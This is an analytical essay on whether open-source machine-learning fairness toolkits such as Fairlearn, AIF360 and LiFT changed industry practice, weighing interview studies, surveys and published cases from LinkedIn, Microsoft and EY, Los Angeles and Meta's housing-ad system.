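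Of the five levels, the review reports more awareness and more use, and a routine in some companies. It reports much less on whether models changed as a result. It also describes barriers that lasted throughout the period. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. A similar number find that practitioners lack the knowledge or training to do it well, and more than 100 find that the available tools and guidelines are too abstract to apply to real projects.

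The trend and the barriers can both be real, since a company may hire its first fairness team but give it only two people for fifty models. Deng and colleagues don't break these counts down by year, so it is hard to tell whether the barriers are shrinking. Their search terms also included "needs" and "challenges", which will have favored studies designed to look for problems.

### Did practice change, or did the interviewees?

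Part of the trend could come from the growth of the research itself. The review contains 33 papers from 2019 to 2021 and 107 from 2023 onward. If one in ten papers in each period mentioned a team using a toolkit, a reader would find about 3 early examples and 11 later ones, even if practice had not changed. Deng and colleagues mostly write that "many" recent studies found something, without giving the share in each period.

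The researchers also talked to different kinds of people in the earlier and later studies. The review cites five earlier studies to show that practitioners were unfamiliar with open-source toolkits, and five later ones to show that practitioners had adopted them. Among the earlier five, one looked at machine learning outside the big technology companies and another at telepsychiatry platforms in India. The people in those studies might be just as unfamiliar with Fairlearn today. Three of the earlier five also share two authors, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh.

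Of the five later studies, two used interviews, one with professional AI auditors and one with specialists in machine-learning fairness. A third was about practitioners who involve users in auditing algorithms. These people would probably know the toolkits in any year. But the later group also includes a survey of developers, so specialists can't account for the whole shift.

The dates are also closer together than "before 2022" and "since 2023" imply. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) conducted the interviews with auditors for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* between April and August 2022. One of the five "before" studies, in which practitioners tried out Fairlearn and AIF360, came out in June 2022. These two studies are evidence for opposite ends of the trend, but they describe almost the same period, and the most obvious difference between them is who took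 part.

For one study in the review, Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which gives better evidence of change than interviewing them once. In the second round, they saw a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as important. This is strong evidence of greater awareness, at least among those 26, but not of toolkit use. Deng and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey in which a larger share of respondents saw fairness as an important concern than in the 2018 survey. The two surveys recruited differently, as noted in the later one, which also measured attitudes rather than toolkit use.

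The reviewers have some stake in the subject. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and Fairlearn began at Microsoft. One of the five, Hanna Wallach, co-wrote Microsoft's 2020 report introducing it. Three of the nine also co-wrote the 2018 study. The review devotes as much space to failures as to progress and urges researchers to look beyond isolated tools, so it would be unfair to call it promotional. A bigger concern may be that all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, so they were partly summarizing their own work.

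Use of the toolkits has almost certainly risen, because it was near zero in 2018. Holstein and colleagues found little fairness testing even among people they considered unusually motivated, so a study that recruits enthusiasts won't necessarily find regular use. But the studies don't provide enough evidence to estimate how many ordinary teams now use a toolkit, and the clearest accounts of routine use come from people whose job is fairness.

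### What changed for auditors and fairness specialists

Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 people who review companies' use of AI, at 23 organizations in seven countries. Some worked inside banks, insurers, retailers and telecommunications companies, while others worked for consultancies, law firms and start-ups that offer audits.

They found that AI ethics audits follow the stages of a financial audit: planning, gathering evidence and reporting. The audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, and the toolkits measure two of these. So by 2022, routinely checking models for bias was part of a recognized job. This is a change in auditors' routines, but developers may still work as they did before.

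The study offers less support for the next two levels. Schiff and colleagues found that audits tended to lack a robust measure of success and were seldom reported outside the company. If an auditor does not track whether a model changed after a bad result, an interview with that auditor can't show whether it did.

In the other study, *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 experts on machine-learning fairness from universities and industry. Their main example was recommender systems, which choose the songs, products or posts a person sees. The experts had learned to settle for good-enough evaluations, which the researchers attribute to competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win support from the rest of the company.

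Jessie Smith's dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), describes the interviews in more detail. Fairness evaluators often work on a separate team from the people who build the model. This protects their independence, because the builders want to ship quickly, but it also means the evaluators can do little unless the builders agree. One expert described product teams that said they were interested but had no time that quarter, and asked the evaluators to come back in three to six months. Other experts said a product manager or someone more senior decided what would count as fair.

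These constraints affect which metrics practitioners calculate. Some experts had no demographic data and could not compare groups, so they measured the system as a whole instead. Several preferred simple metrics because executives would understand them, and one accepted that a simple metric might be worse but saw it as a starting point. In the lender example, the average odds difference would suit a presentation to executives, but it hid the growing gap in false-positive rates.

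Some of the experts still found problems by reading complaints on social media, much as the teams in 2018 had. But they now did so deliberately, partly because an embarrassing complaint helped them get permission to investigate. Smith points out a drawback of this approach: someone has to suffer the harm before the company looks for it.

Compared with 2018, these specialists have a job, a method, some standing in the company and at least the beginnings of a routine. They mostly lack authority over the decision, which a better toolkit would not give them.

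### Habit as a predictor of use

Surveys can also compare people who use a toolkit often with people who rarely do. Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 people in the software industry in September 2024. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and screened for programming knowledge and familiarity with fairness toolkits. Only 14% were data scientists, data analysts or data engineers, while a quarter were software developers or programmers and 15% were project managers.

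The survey follows a standard model of why people adopt a technology. Respondents rated statements about how much a toolkit would help them do their job (expected performance), how easy it was to use, whether people who mattered to them thought they should use it, and whether they had the resources and support to do so. Other statements covered enjoyment, habit (how automatic using the toolkit had become) and how strongly they intended to use one. Respondents also answered a single question about how often they used a toolkit.

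Voria and colleagues then estimated how well each factor predicted intention and use with the other factors held constant. A coefficient of 0.47 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the predictor scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on the outcome. The last column gives an approximate 95% range, calculated from the standard deviations in the paper.

| Predictor | Result | Coefficient | Approximate range |
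|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | Intention | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| Habit | Intention | 0.32 | 0.14 to 0.50 |
| Ease of use | Intention | 0.06 | −0.12 to 0.23 |
| Other people's opinion | Intention | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.14 |
| Resources and support | Intention | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| Habit | Use | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Intention | Use | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| Resources and support | Use | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.20 |

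The paper reports a coefficient of 0.543 for habit and use, which looks like a typo. Its other figures for the same relationship, including an average of 0.455 over 10,000 resamplings of the data, suggest about 0.45, so two digits may be swapped. Habit is the strongest predictor of use with either value.

Voria and colleagues recommend building toolkits into daily workflows. That may be good advice, but the survey can't show that habit causes use, because it measured both at the same time in the same people. Use may instead produce the habit, since someone who runs Fairlearn every week will naturally say that running it has become automatic. Questions about habit and frequency of use also measure nearly the same thing, so the answers are bound to correlate strongly.

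A third factor, such as a company rule, could also produce both frequent use and a strong habit. If a lender requires a fairness check before every release, its analysts will report both because of the rule, and both may disappear if the lender drops it. Voria and colleagues asked whether respondents' companies required a toolkit, but the paper's main results don't include the answers.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by measuring habit in January and use in June among people who used a toolkit equally often at the start. Better still, they could add a toolkit to the standard workflow of randomly chosen teams and see who still used it after the prompts stopped.

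Voria and colleagues found no statistically significant link between organizational support and either the intention to use the toolkits or actual use. This is the most surprising finding, because it seems to contradict the 120 or more papers that report a lack of support. They suggest that practitioners adopt the toolkits on their own initiative because they expect them to work. But the estimated range for the link between support and use runs from about zero to 0.20, which includes the estimate for the statistically significant link between intention and use. The data are therefore consistent with support having no effect on use, and also with it having as large an effect as intention.

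The screening may also explain some of the disagreement. The survey was meant to include only people who already knew the toolkits, so it probably left out many developers who lacked support, such as those whose employers never gave them time to learn about the toolkits. Support might also matter more at a later stage, because anyone can install Fairlearn without permission, but delaying a release because of what it measures requires a manager's backing.

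Deng and colleagues write in their review that this survey found fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially when their organizations explicitly supported learning and adopting the toolkits. The survey did not find that. Organizational support had no significant effect, and the paper's advice to organizations comes from its discussion of what they should do. The survey also could not show that anything had become habitual, because participants answered it only once. It is one of hundreds of citations in the review, but Deng and colleagues use it to support the claim that fairness testing has become routine, which is the part of the trend with the least evidence elsewhere.

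### What gets in the way inside companies

The most common complaint in the review is that companies put speed and revenue first. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2019 to 2025 in which responsible AI teams were short of staff and had to work to timetables set by product teams. Managers assigned engineers to the main model, which left few people with the technical skill to test it for fairness. In two recent studies, practitioners said they had time only for a superficial check and knew they could have done a deeper one. Some of their colleagues avoided the work and chose projects with better resources.

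Toolkits make measurement easier, and practitioners in several studies praised the libraries for sparing them from writing everything themselves. But computing a metric may take much less work than acting on it. For example, a lender's analyst can calculate approval rates by group in ten minutes, but collecting better records on one group could take months, and a manager would have to agree to wait.

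In a 2021 interview study, Rakova and colleagues compared how companies organized responsible AI work with how practitioners wanted it organized. Deng and colleagues cite it among the studies in which a fast, profit-driven culture left the work short of resources. They also cite it as showing that some developers believed their own work raised no responsible AI issues. Developers who believe that have no reason to open a toolkit, however good its documentation is.

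*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) likewise points to gaps between what the designers of fairness tools intend and how people use them, and attributes some of those gaps to organizations. Smith cites the study for the finding that business imperatives often drive decisions about fairness. The experts Smith interviewed agreed, and several said that fairness work survived only if it helped revenue or at least did not threaten it.

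Small companies seem to have the hardest time. In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, people at start-ups often saw the value of testing for bias or explaining a model, but the pressure to survive left little room for either. Even a free library takes time to learn, though free software ought to help these companies most because they can't afford to build their own.

Company-level surveys mostly question executives. The review describes one by Jacques Bughin, published in 2024, of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. They broadly agreed that their companies had responsible AI policies but struggled to put guidelines into practice, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of building a system. A survey like this is better evidence of awareness than of use, because executives are more likely to know whether a policy exists than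 whether anyone uses a toolkit such as Fairlearn.

For the toolkits, the complaint that tools are too abstract is about which stages of development they cover. Most evaluate a model's predictions, but Deng and colleagues report that practitioners wanted help at other stages, such as labeling data, choosing inputs and deciding what the model should predict. Holstein and colleagues heard much the same in 2018 from teams that looked first to their data when they wanted to improve fairness. The toolkits have improved since then, but this mismatch remains.

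Practitioners also wanted tools for their own industry. A hospital may need a check that accounts for clinical guidelines, while a lender must follow legal definitions of discrimination and limits on collecting demographic data. For a music service, fairness may mean how often new artists get recommended, and each recommendation changes what people listen to next. Users of a general library have to work all of this out themselves. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed anything designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development. Researchers developed many of these together with practitioners.

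Practitioners also told researchers that regulation and reputation were powerful arguments in persuading their companies to invest. Some studies found that work on explanations gained support when customers asked for it. A customer request gives the product team its own reason to care, so the fairness team doesn't have to persuade it.

Most of this evidence concerns predictive models such as the lender's. Deng and colleagues note that few of the studies looked specifically at generative AI, and they say researchers still need to study leading AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Practitioners who build chatbots have said that the standard fairness libraries are of little use to them. Those libraries compare decisions across groups, but a team building a chatbot may need to know whether it becomes manipulative over a long conversation.

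## Reported cases in which a toolkit altered a real system

Interviews rarely show whether a particular model changed, because people tend to describe their work in general terms and without naming their employer. The few published cases are more specific. They name the system and the metric, and usually give figures from before and after a repair. Of three prominent cases involving an open-source fairness toolkit, only LinkedIn's describes a change to a live product. Meta made a larger and better-documented change to its housing ads, but it did so after a lawsuit and used software it had built itself.

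### Connection suggestions at LinkedIn

LinkedIn released the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT), which checks datasets and algorithms for bias, in August 2020. The toolkit grew out of research that began in 2017, and the company had already used it internally for a year, according to Tech Brew's *LinkedIn open sources algorithmic auditing toolkit* (2020).

The clearest change was to People You May Know, LinkedIn's feature for suggesting new connections. A ranking that favors active members can leave out good connections who seldom log in. LinkedIn re-ranked the suggestions using equal opportunity and equalized odds, so that qualified members got equal representation whether they used the site often or rarely. Invitations to infrequent members rose by 5.44% and connections by 4.8%, with little effect on frequent members, according to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection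 suggestion algorithm*.

This case reaches the level of decision because LinkedIn changed what a live product showed people, and arguably the level of outcome because infrequent members gained connections. But the conditions were unusually favorable. LinkedIn had the expertise because it had built the toolkit. It adjusted the ranking by how often members log in, which it already knew, so it needed no data on sex or race and did not face the legal problem that separate cutoffs raise for a lender. The change also did little harm to engagement, which surprised LinkedIn because it had expected some measures to fall. This fits what Smith's experts said about fairness work surviving when it does not threaten revenue.

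LiFT's own contribution is less clear. VentureBeat describes the re-ranking as part of LinkedIn's toolkit work, which leaves open whether a measurement prompted the change or the engineers were already considering it. The figures also come from LinkedIn itself.

LinkedIn also used LiFT on a model that detects harassing messages, but left that model unchanged. The researchers compared the model's precision, here the share of flagged messages that really are harassing, across regions and genders. In a passage quoted by BigDATAwire (2020), they reported slightly higher precision for English-speaking women in the United States than for those in Britain. They called this "an acceptable design trade-off" because people verify whatever the model flags. That argument is reasonable for precision, since a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm, but it would not work for harassing messages that the model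 misses, which no reviewer sees. The case reaches only the level of use, though LinkedIn did publish the unequal result and its reason for not changing the model.

LinkedIn remained interested in fairness after releasing LiFT. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes putting fairness into practice across the company's products. This suggests that fairness work was becoming somewhat more routine there, though not necessarily through LiFT.

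### A loan model from Microsoft and EY

The most detailed figures for Fairlearn come from a white paper by staff at the consultancy EY and at Microsoft, which started the toolkit. In *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit*, Dudík, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 70% of more than 300,000 past loan applications to predict who would default. The model rejected anyone whose predicted risk was above a cutoff. It did not use sex as an input, but its errors on the remaining 30% differed between men and women.

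They chose equalized odds because both kinds of error hurt applicants. A wrongful rejection denies a loan to someone who would repay it, while an approval that ends in default damages the borrower's credit and may lead to bankruptcy. They then tried two of Fairlearn's methods for reducing disparities. One sets separate cutoffs for men and women. The other retrains the model many times with different weights on the training records and keeps a version that balances the errors.

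| Error | Original model | Separate cutoffs | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, of women who would repay | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Rejected, of men who would repay | 35% | 31% | 33% |
| Approved, of women who would default | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| Approved, of men who would default | 31% | 35% | 33% |
| Larger of the two gaps | 8 points | 1 point | 1 point |

The separate cutoffs require the lender to know each applicant's sex when it decides, which Dudík and colleagues note is illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The retrained model doesn't need that information to make a decision, but they warn that using sex during training may also cause legal problems.

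The lender's cost-weighted error rate was 0.32 before and after either repair, but the retrained model wrongly rejected more applicants. Rejections rose by 5 percentage points among women who would repay and fell by only 2 points among men who would, raising the overall rate of wrongful rejection from 30% to 32%. Among 100,000 applicants, 8% of whom would default, roughly 1,840 more creditworthy people would be rejected and 160 fewer loans would end in default. These changes cancel out for the lender because the white paper assumes that a default costs 11.5 times as much as a wrongful rejection. Dudík and colleagues consider that ratio realistic and acknowledge that it also simplifies the arithmetic.

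They describe some of the retrained models as candidates for deployment but do not report that any lender deployed one. Fairlearn's documentation describes the work as showing how the toolkit "could be used". Shahsavarifar, in *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models*, an article on EY's website, likewise writes that the two firms collaborated to "explore" its use. The case therefore reaches the level of use. It is good evidence that Fairlearn can shrink a gap on past data, but it provides no evidence that any applicant received a different lending decision.

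### A diversion program in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had set up a unit to offer social services, as an alternative to ordinary sentencing, to people who repeatedly face misdemeanor charges. The unit could help only a limited number, so it wanted to find those most likely to return to court. Rodolfa and colleagues, a group that includes makers of Aequitas, developed a model to identify them (*Case Study*, 2020).

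Because the program offers help, Rodolfa and colleagues wanted people who needed it to have an equal chance of getting it, whatever their ethnicity. They therefore compared each group's recall (true-positive rate), which here is the share of people who would return to court that the model puts on its list. Hispanic people were underrepresented among the 150 people with the highest scores. Rodolfa and colleagues corrected this with a separate cutoff for each group, and precision fell from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 to 106 people on the list who would have returned to court.

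More equal access to the program seems worth losing three correct names. But the office was only "exploring deploying" the models, so this decision was only proposed. If the office had gone ahead, separate cutoffs by ethnicity might also have faced the legal objections described earlier. The toolkit's part was modest too, since Rodolfa and colleagues cite Aequitas as a tool for auditing models but wrote the method for setting the cutoffs themselves.

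### Meta's housing ads

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its system for showing housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. The court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, and had to build a system to reduce the disparities, according to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The department announced that the two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023 and that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026.

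Meta called its system the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how it works. When an advertiser chooses an audience, Meta calculates each group's share of all the ads that this audience has recently seen. It then compares that with the group's share of the showings (impressions) of this particular ad:

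variance = ½ × the sum, over groups, of |share of this ad's impressions − expected share|

If men and women should each account for 50% of impressions but the ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%, the fraction of impressions that would have to move. Meta's engineers chose this baseline because the advertiser's choice of audience does not depend on Meta's ranking algorithm, so a large gap may indicate unfairness in the ranking. To close the gap, VRS raises or lowers the ad's bid in the automated auction for each space on a user's screen. VRS does not receive the individual user's sex or race. Meta measures the gap for whole audiences, estimating race from surnames and zip codes.

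In a two-week randomized test on the live system, Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. Meta then applied VRS to all housing ads in the United States. This is a change at the level of decision, and the test provides a comparison that most of the toolkit cases lack.

Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, checked the results against the settlement's targets in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). It reported that 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had a variance of 10% or less by estimated race from May to August 2024, above the required 81.0%. For sex, the result was 95.1% and the target 91.7%. But Guidehouse calculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied, and Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, with the department's consent.

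Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested VRS without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought pairs of identical ads and labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turns VRS on. Because real housing ads must carry the label, they advertised other things, such as golf, a hair product and universities. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it.

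Across all 36 pairs, however, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.0% more. In four of six pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared saw the ad less, which Imana and colleagues call leveling down. The settlement permits this because its metric counts impressions, not people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as perfectly balanced. Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method that splits the advertiser's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than VRS did, at lower cost.

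VRS changed who saw the ads, but none of these tests measured whether anyone found a home.

Another experiment helps separate the effect of the software from that of the law. Meta also applies VRS to job and credit ads, but does so voluntarily, without court-approved targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. Without VRS, 60–65% of its audience was Black. With the housing label, this fell to 43–44%, close to the expected share. With the job or credit label, it was 55–60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. They infer that Meta holds those ads to a looser standard. This small test, with one ad and three audiences, suggests that VRS made much more difference where Meta had a legal target to meet.

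An open-source toolkit could easily have calculated Meta's metric. But it would not have supplied control over the auction or the estimates of race, and it could not have made Meta accept a system that raises advertisers' costs.

### Which cases get published

Companies choose which cases to publish, so the published cases don't show how often toolkits change systems. Two reported successes could come from 100 lenders that ran a toolkit or from 1,000, and other lenders may have changed a model without writing about it. Those reporting the results also often have a stake in them. Microsoft co-wrote the Fairlearn case, LinkedIn supplied the figures on its own product, and IBM researchers reported the chip manufacturer's gain from AI Explainability 360. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Dudík and colleagues list several limitations of their own analysis.

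Companies also have a reason not to publicize successes. A lender that announces it has fixed an unfair model admits that it treated earlier applicants unfairly, and its lawyers may advise against that. The small number of published cases is therefore only weak evidence that toolkits rarely change real systems.

Company accounts can also mislead readers about why a system changed. Timmaraju and colleagues write that the wish to improve "equitable access to livelihood opportunities" motivated VRS, and they don't mention the lawsuit in their introduction or conclusion. Someone who read only their paper could easily take VRS for a voluntary reform. However, they also describe several years of work in consultation with advocates and policymakers, so some of it may predate the suit.

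Results on past data can overstate what a repair will do in practice. Meta's engineers first tried VRS in a simulation built from logged auctions, where it cut the share of ads above the 10% line by 92% for gender and 68% for race. In live use, the reductions were 76% and 54%. The Fairlearn and Los Angeles results have not been tested in live use. The Fairlearn data also presumably exclude applicants the original lenders rejected, since every record shows whether the applicant defaulted. The model may do worse on such people.

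The reports on LiFT, Fairlearn and Aequitas are all about six years old. The newer evidence comes from outsiders who test companies' systems, as Imana and colleagues did. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025) attempts such a test on the search tool that recruiters use, because the improvements there were reported by LinkedIn itself. Outsiders can check whether a system now treats groups more equally, but they usually can't tell whether a toolkit contributed to the change.

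## What people do when handed a fairness toolkit

Researchers can see a toolkit's contribution more directly by giving practitioners a toolkit and a problem and watching what they do. The published studies of this kind are small, and most aimed to improve the toolkits rather than test their effect. The most informative one, from Delft University of Technology, suggests that people new to fairness start measuring it after an introduction to a toolkit, but that many then accept the numbers without asking what they mean.

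### Three early studies

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) asked whether the toolkits were fit for commercial use. They held a focus group to learn which toolkits practitioners knew, then compared the features of six of them. They also interviewed practitioners who had dealt with fairness problems, and checked the results with an anonymous survey.

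In slides on the paper, Thirunahari lists gaps in the toolkits, including a steep learning curve, little guidance on choosing a metric, little information about mitigation, and difficulty fitting a toolkit into a team's existing code. Some toolkits overloaded users with information, while others oversimplified complex results. The slides also quote the paper's warning that a badly designed toolkit "could engender false confidence in flawed algorithms".

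In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) came closer to observing a decision. They gave 20 practitioners a simulated scenario that involved making critical decisions with fairness toolkits, then surveyed and interviewed them. The toolkits strongly influenced the participants' decisions, although participants thought the way they presented results needed a lot of improvement. This is some evidence that practitioners will act on fairness results when nothing discourages them from doing so. But the scenario required them to use the toolkits, and their decisions didn't affect any real deadlines or revenue.

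In a 2022 study, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched eleven practitioners try Fairlearn and AIF360. They also ran an anonymous online survey to see whether others had similar experiences. The interviewees recognized the limits of their knowledge and wanted help from subject-area experts. Lee and Singh also co-wrote this study, so the three early studies are not entirely independent.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) report in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, the Delft study, that participants in these early studies often changed the definition of their modeling task to fit the tools. The researchers consider this inappropriate, and it could hide a problem. Suppose the lender's model predicts the dollar loss on each loan, and the lender uses that figure to set the interest rate. Many fairness metrics need a yes-or-no prediction, so an analyst relabels every predicted loss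 above $5,000 as "high". Two borrowers from different groups carry the same real risk, but the model predicts losses of $5,500 for one and $9,000 for the other. Both count as "high", so the metric treats them as equal, although the second borrower pays a higher rate.

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), an analysis of how toolkits portray the work of AI ethics, classifies all three early studies as work on usability and functionality. Balayn and colleagues believed theirs was the first study to compare how practitioners work with and without a toolkit.

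### Two health-care tasks and a tutorial

Balayn and colleagues recruited 30 practitioners between April and June 2022 and interviewed them online. Eleven had already used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360, and ten had no practical experience with fairness. All of them were first asked to investigate whether machine learning could help a hospital predict which patients would return within 30 days. They worked in a notebook with the hospital's data already loaded.

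Participants explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. They could write code but did not have to, because Balayn and colleagues had prepared snippets. When a participant described a step that matched a snippet, the interviewer provided the code, and the participant could react to real results. This saved time, but it means the study mostly recorded what people said they would do, and much less of what they could build by themselves.

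The 20 people who knew a toolkit had one loaded in the notebook and did only this task, in sessions of about an hour. The ten novices then took a tutorial, five on Fairlearn and five on AIF360, and did a second task, which was to predict which people would make heavy use of medical services, to help an insurer set prices. Their sessions lasted about two hours.

Both tasks contained problems that a careful practitioner might notice. Some were already in the data or the brief, and the researchers planted others. A toolkit that compares predictions across groups could help with only some of these problems.

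| Problem | Task | What a comparison of groups could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 74% of patients are white, 20% are African American, and four other categories share the rest | Hospital | Worse predictions for the smaller groups, if there are any |
| Region closely tracks race | Hospital | A gap between racial groups, but not that region is behind it |
| 21% of weights are missing, mostly women's | Insurer | Worse predictions for women, if the analyst has dropped those records |
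| The 30-day limit has no stated justification | Hospital | Nothing |
| The insurer may charge people more because they need more care | Insurer | Nothing |

The novices did not naturally think about fairness during the hospital task. After the tutorial, they discussed how the insurer's model might treat groups unfairly, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and began to suggest mitigations. Some of these discussions were superficial. One novice said that seeing the toolkit at work made them realize "there's bias everywhere". Another could imagine running a quick check and finding something they hadn't thought of.

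People may have known slightly more at the start than this implies. Three people without fairness experience compared the model's results across groups even though they didn't know the concept of equalized odds. They had worked in machine learning longer than most, so the tutorial may mainly have given them a name and ready-made code for something they already did.

Balayn and colleagues saw no evidence that the toolkits made participants more or less likely to consider wider harms, for example by questioning the 30-day limit or the use of health predictions to set prices. This isn't surprising, since neither toolkit has a metric for whether a model should be built.

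People who already used a toolkit valued it mainly for speed and communication. One said the toolkit helped business colleagues who can't code to connect with the topic. The choice of toolkit seemed to matter little. Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference between Fairlearn and AIF360 users in how they thought about harm, and people often gave the same reason for choosing different toolkits. One called Fairlearn the natural choice for users of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, while another praised AIF360 for its compatibility with the same library. Users often knew only one of the two toolkits.

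### Mistakes a toolkit may not prevent

A common mistake in fairness work is to delete the sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, and assume this removes the bias. In the hospital data, a model without the race column could still use region, which the researchers had made a proxy, or stand-in, for race. One participant said the interviewer's mention of proxies made them realize that "just protecting some variables" does not remove bias completely.

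A toolkit can expose the mistake of assuming that a model is fair because it doesn't use sex or race as an input. Microsoft and EY tested a loan model that never used sex as an input, and Fairlearn still showed different error rates for men and women. But an analyst who deletes race from the whole dataset, instead of only from the model's inputs, can no longer use that dataset to check whether error rates differ by race.

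Routine data cleaning can also cause unfairness. Some of the most experienced participants relied on flawed rules of thumb, such as that removing records with missing values always improves a model. In the insurer's data, this would have removed far more women than men. A fairness metric might then show worse predictions for women, but the analyst would still have to work out that the cleaning had caused them.

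Participants found it harder to choose a metric than to calculate one. Eleven of the 30 would use every metric available. One of them, aware that there were "a million different metrics", planned to compute demographic parity and then "go down the list". But people who compute every metric still have to choose between them when the results conflict, as they did when the lender lowered group B's cutoff.

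But calculating everything isn't necessarily careless. Four of those 11 also gave a reason for caring more about some metrics than others, such as some errors being worse than others. Nine participants, including some of the 11, would bring in outside information such as the law or a doctor's opinion. One said they wouldn't know which metric to look at but a doctor would.

Four participants agreed that a single metric such as demographic parity was not enough, but thought that another metric, such as equalized odds, would make up for its limits. This works for some limits, since equalized odds, unlike demographic parity, takes account of who actually needs care. But neither metric can measure what a wrong prediction does to a patient's family, which was one of the limits the researchers had in mind when they chose the tasks.

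Participants also had reasons to avoid the toolkits' mitigation methods. Six preferred to change the data, and one of them thought more data had always been the best way to make a model more accurate. Another participant thought they couldn't change bias in the data because it reflected the real world. A third worried about methods that flip some of a model's outputs after training, because a company would find it hard to admit publicly to using them. One said they would have to read up on the methods before choosing. These attitudes could partly explain why mitigation code is so scarce in public projects.

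### How many took the toolkit at face value

Balayn and colleagues judged that 12 of the 30 participants took the toolkit at face value. These participants applied every metric without considering whether it suited the task, and called a model satisfactory once certain metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values. They were six of the ten novices, four of the nine with some fairness experience, and two of the 11 with the most. The years of experience listed in the paper suggest that "some" meant a year or less and "the most" meant at least two years.

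The pattern is plausible, but the groups are tiny. If experience made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the novices and the most experienced group about 8% of the time. Deciding who took a toolkit "at face value" also involves some judgment, because someone can trust the code and still doubt what a good score means. One participant quoted in the paper as an example of uncritical trust had "faith" in a toolkit as long as it implemented the techniques correctly, but the paper's supplement lists the same person among five who warned that fairness metrics could become checkboxes.

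How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter as much as how long they had worked on it. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without reflecting on what they meant. All ten who had spent time with researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose metrics according to the case. Courses did not reliably help. Four participants had taken ethics courses that introduced a toolkit, yet raised no harms during the interview. Another had learned through worked cases and identified several.

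The paper's title asks whether the toolkits create a "checkbox culture", in which people run a check just to say they have. More than half of the participants with more fairness experience had concerns about the toolkits. One said that fairness is "just a small checkbox" for many companies and that toolkits would narrow the view of anyone who used them blindly. Another thought the toolkits had the opposite effect, because the variety of options shows people that no fixed set of steps will produce a fair model.

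The sessions support the worry that some people, especially beginners, use toolkits as checkboxes, but it is much less clear that the toolkits make them do so. Participants with little machine-learning experience also failed to question accuracy as a measure of performance, a well-known mistake unrelated to fairness software, so they might have treated any number the same way. And if toolkits narrowed people's thinking, the novices should have mentioned fewer of the wider harms after the tutorial than before it, but Balayn and colleagues saw no such change. On this evidence, the toolkits do little to prevent uncritical use.

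### Whether the toolkit caused the change

The novices' shift toward measuring fairness is the best evidence in these studies that introducing people to a toolkit changes how they work. But the software was only one of several things they encountered between the two tasks.

The tutorial was also a lesson in fairness. The interviewers explained the concept, showed how to calculate it under different definitions, and demonstrated mitigation methods using a third dataset, on credit default. They answered questions during both the tutorial and the second task. The same lesson without software might have had a similar effect. After the tutorial, participants could also guess what the interviewers were interested in, and people who have just had a lesson on fairness will probably mention it in the next exercise.

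Everyone did the hospital task first, so practice could account for some of the change too. The insurer's brief may also have brought fairness to mind more easily, since people are used to judging whether insurance prices are fair. Balayn and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing two tasks from the same field with similar data, and they avoided the credit and criminal-justice examples that practitioners may already know from fairness tutorials. They did not reverse the task order for half of the novices, which would have been a simple check.

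The interviewers' questions may also have influenced what people did. To limit this, Balayn and colleagues didn't ask about people's fairness experience at the start, and waited until after the second task to ask directly about harms the novices had missed. But while people worked, the interviewers asked why they took each step, especially steps connected with possible harms, such as rebalancing the data.

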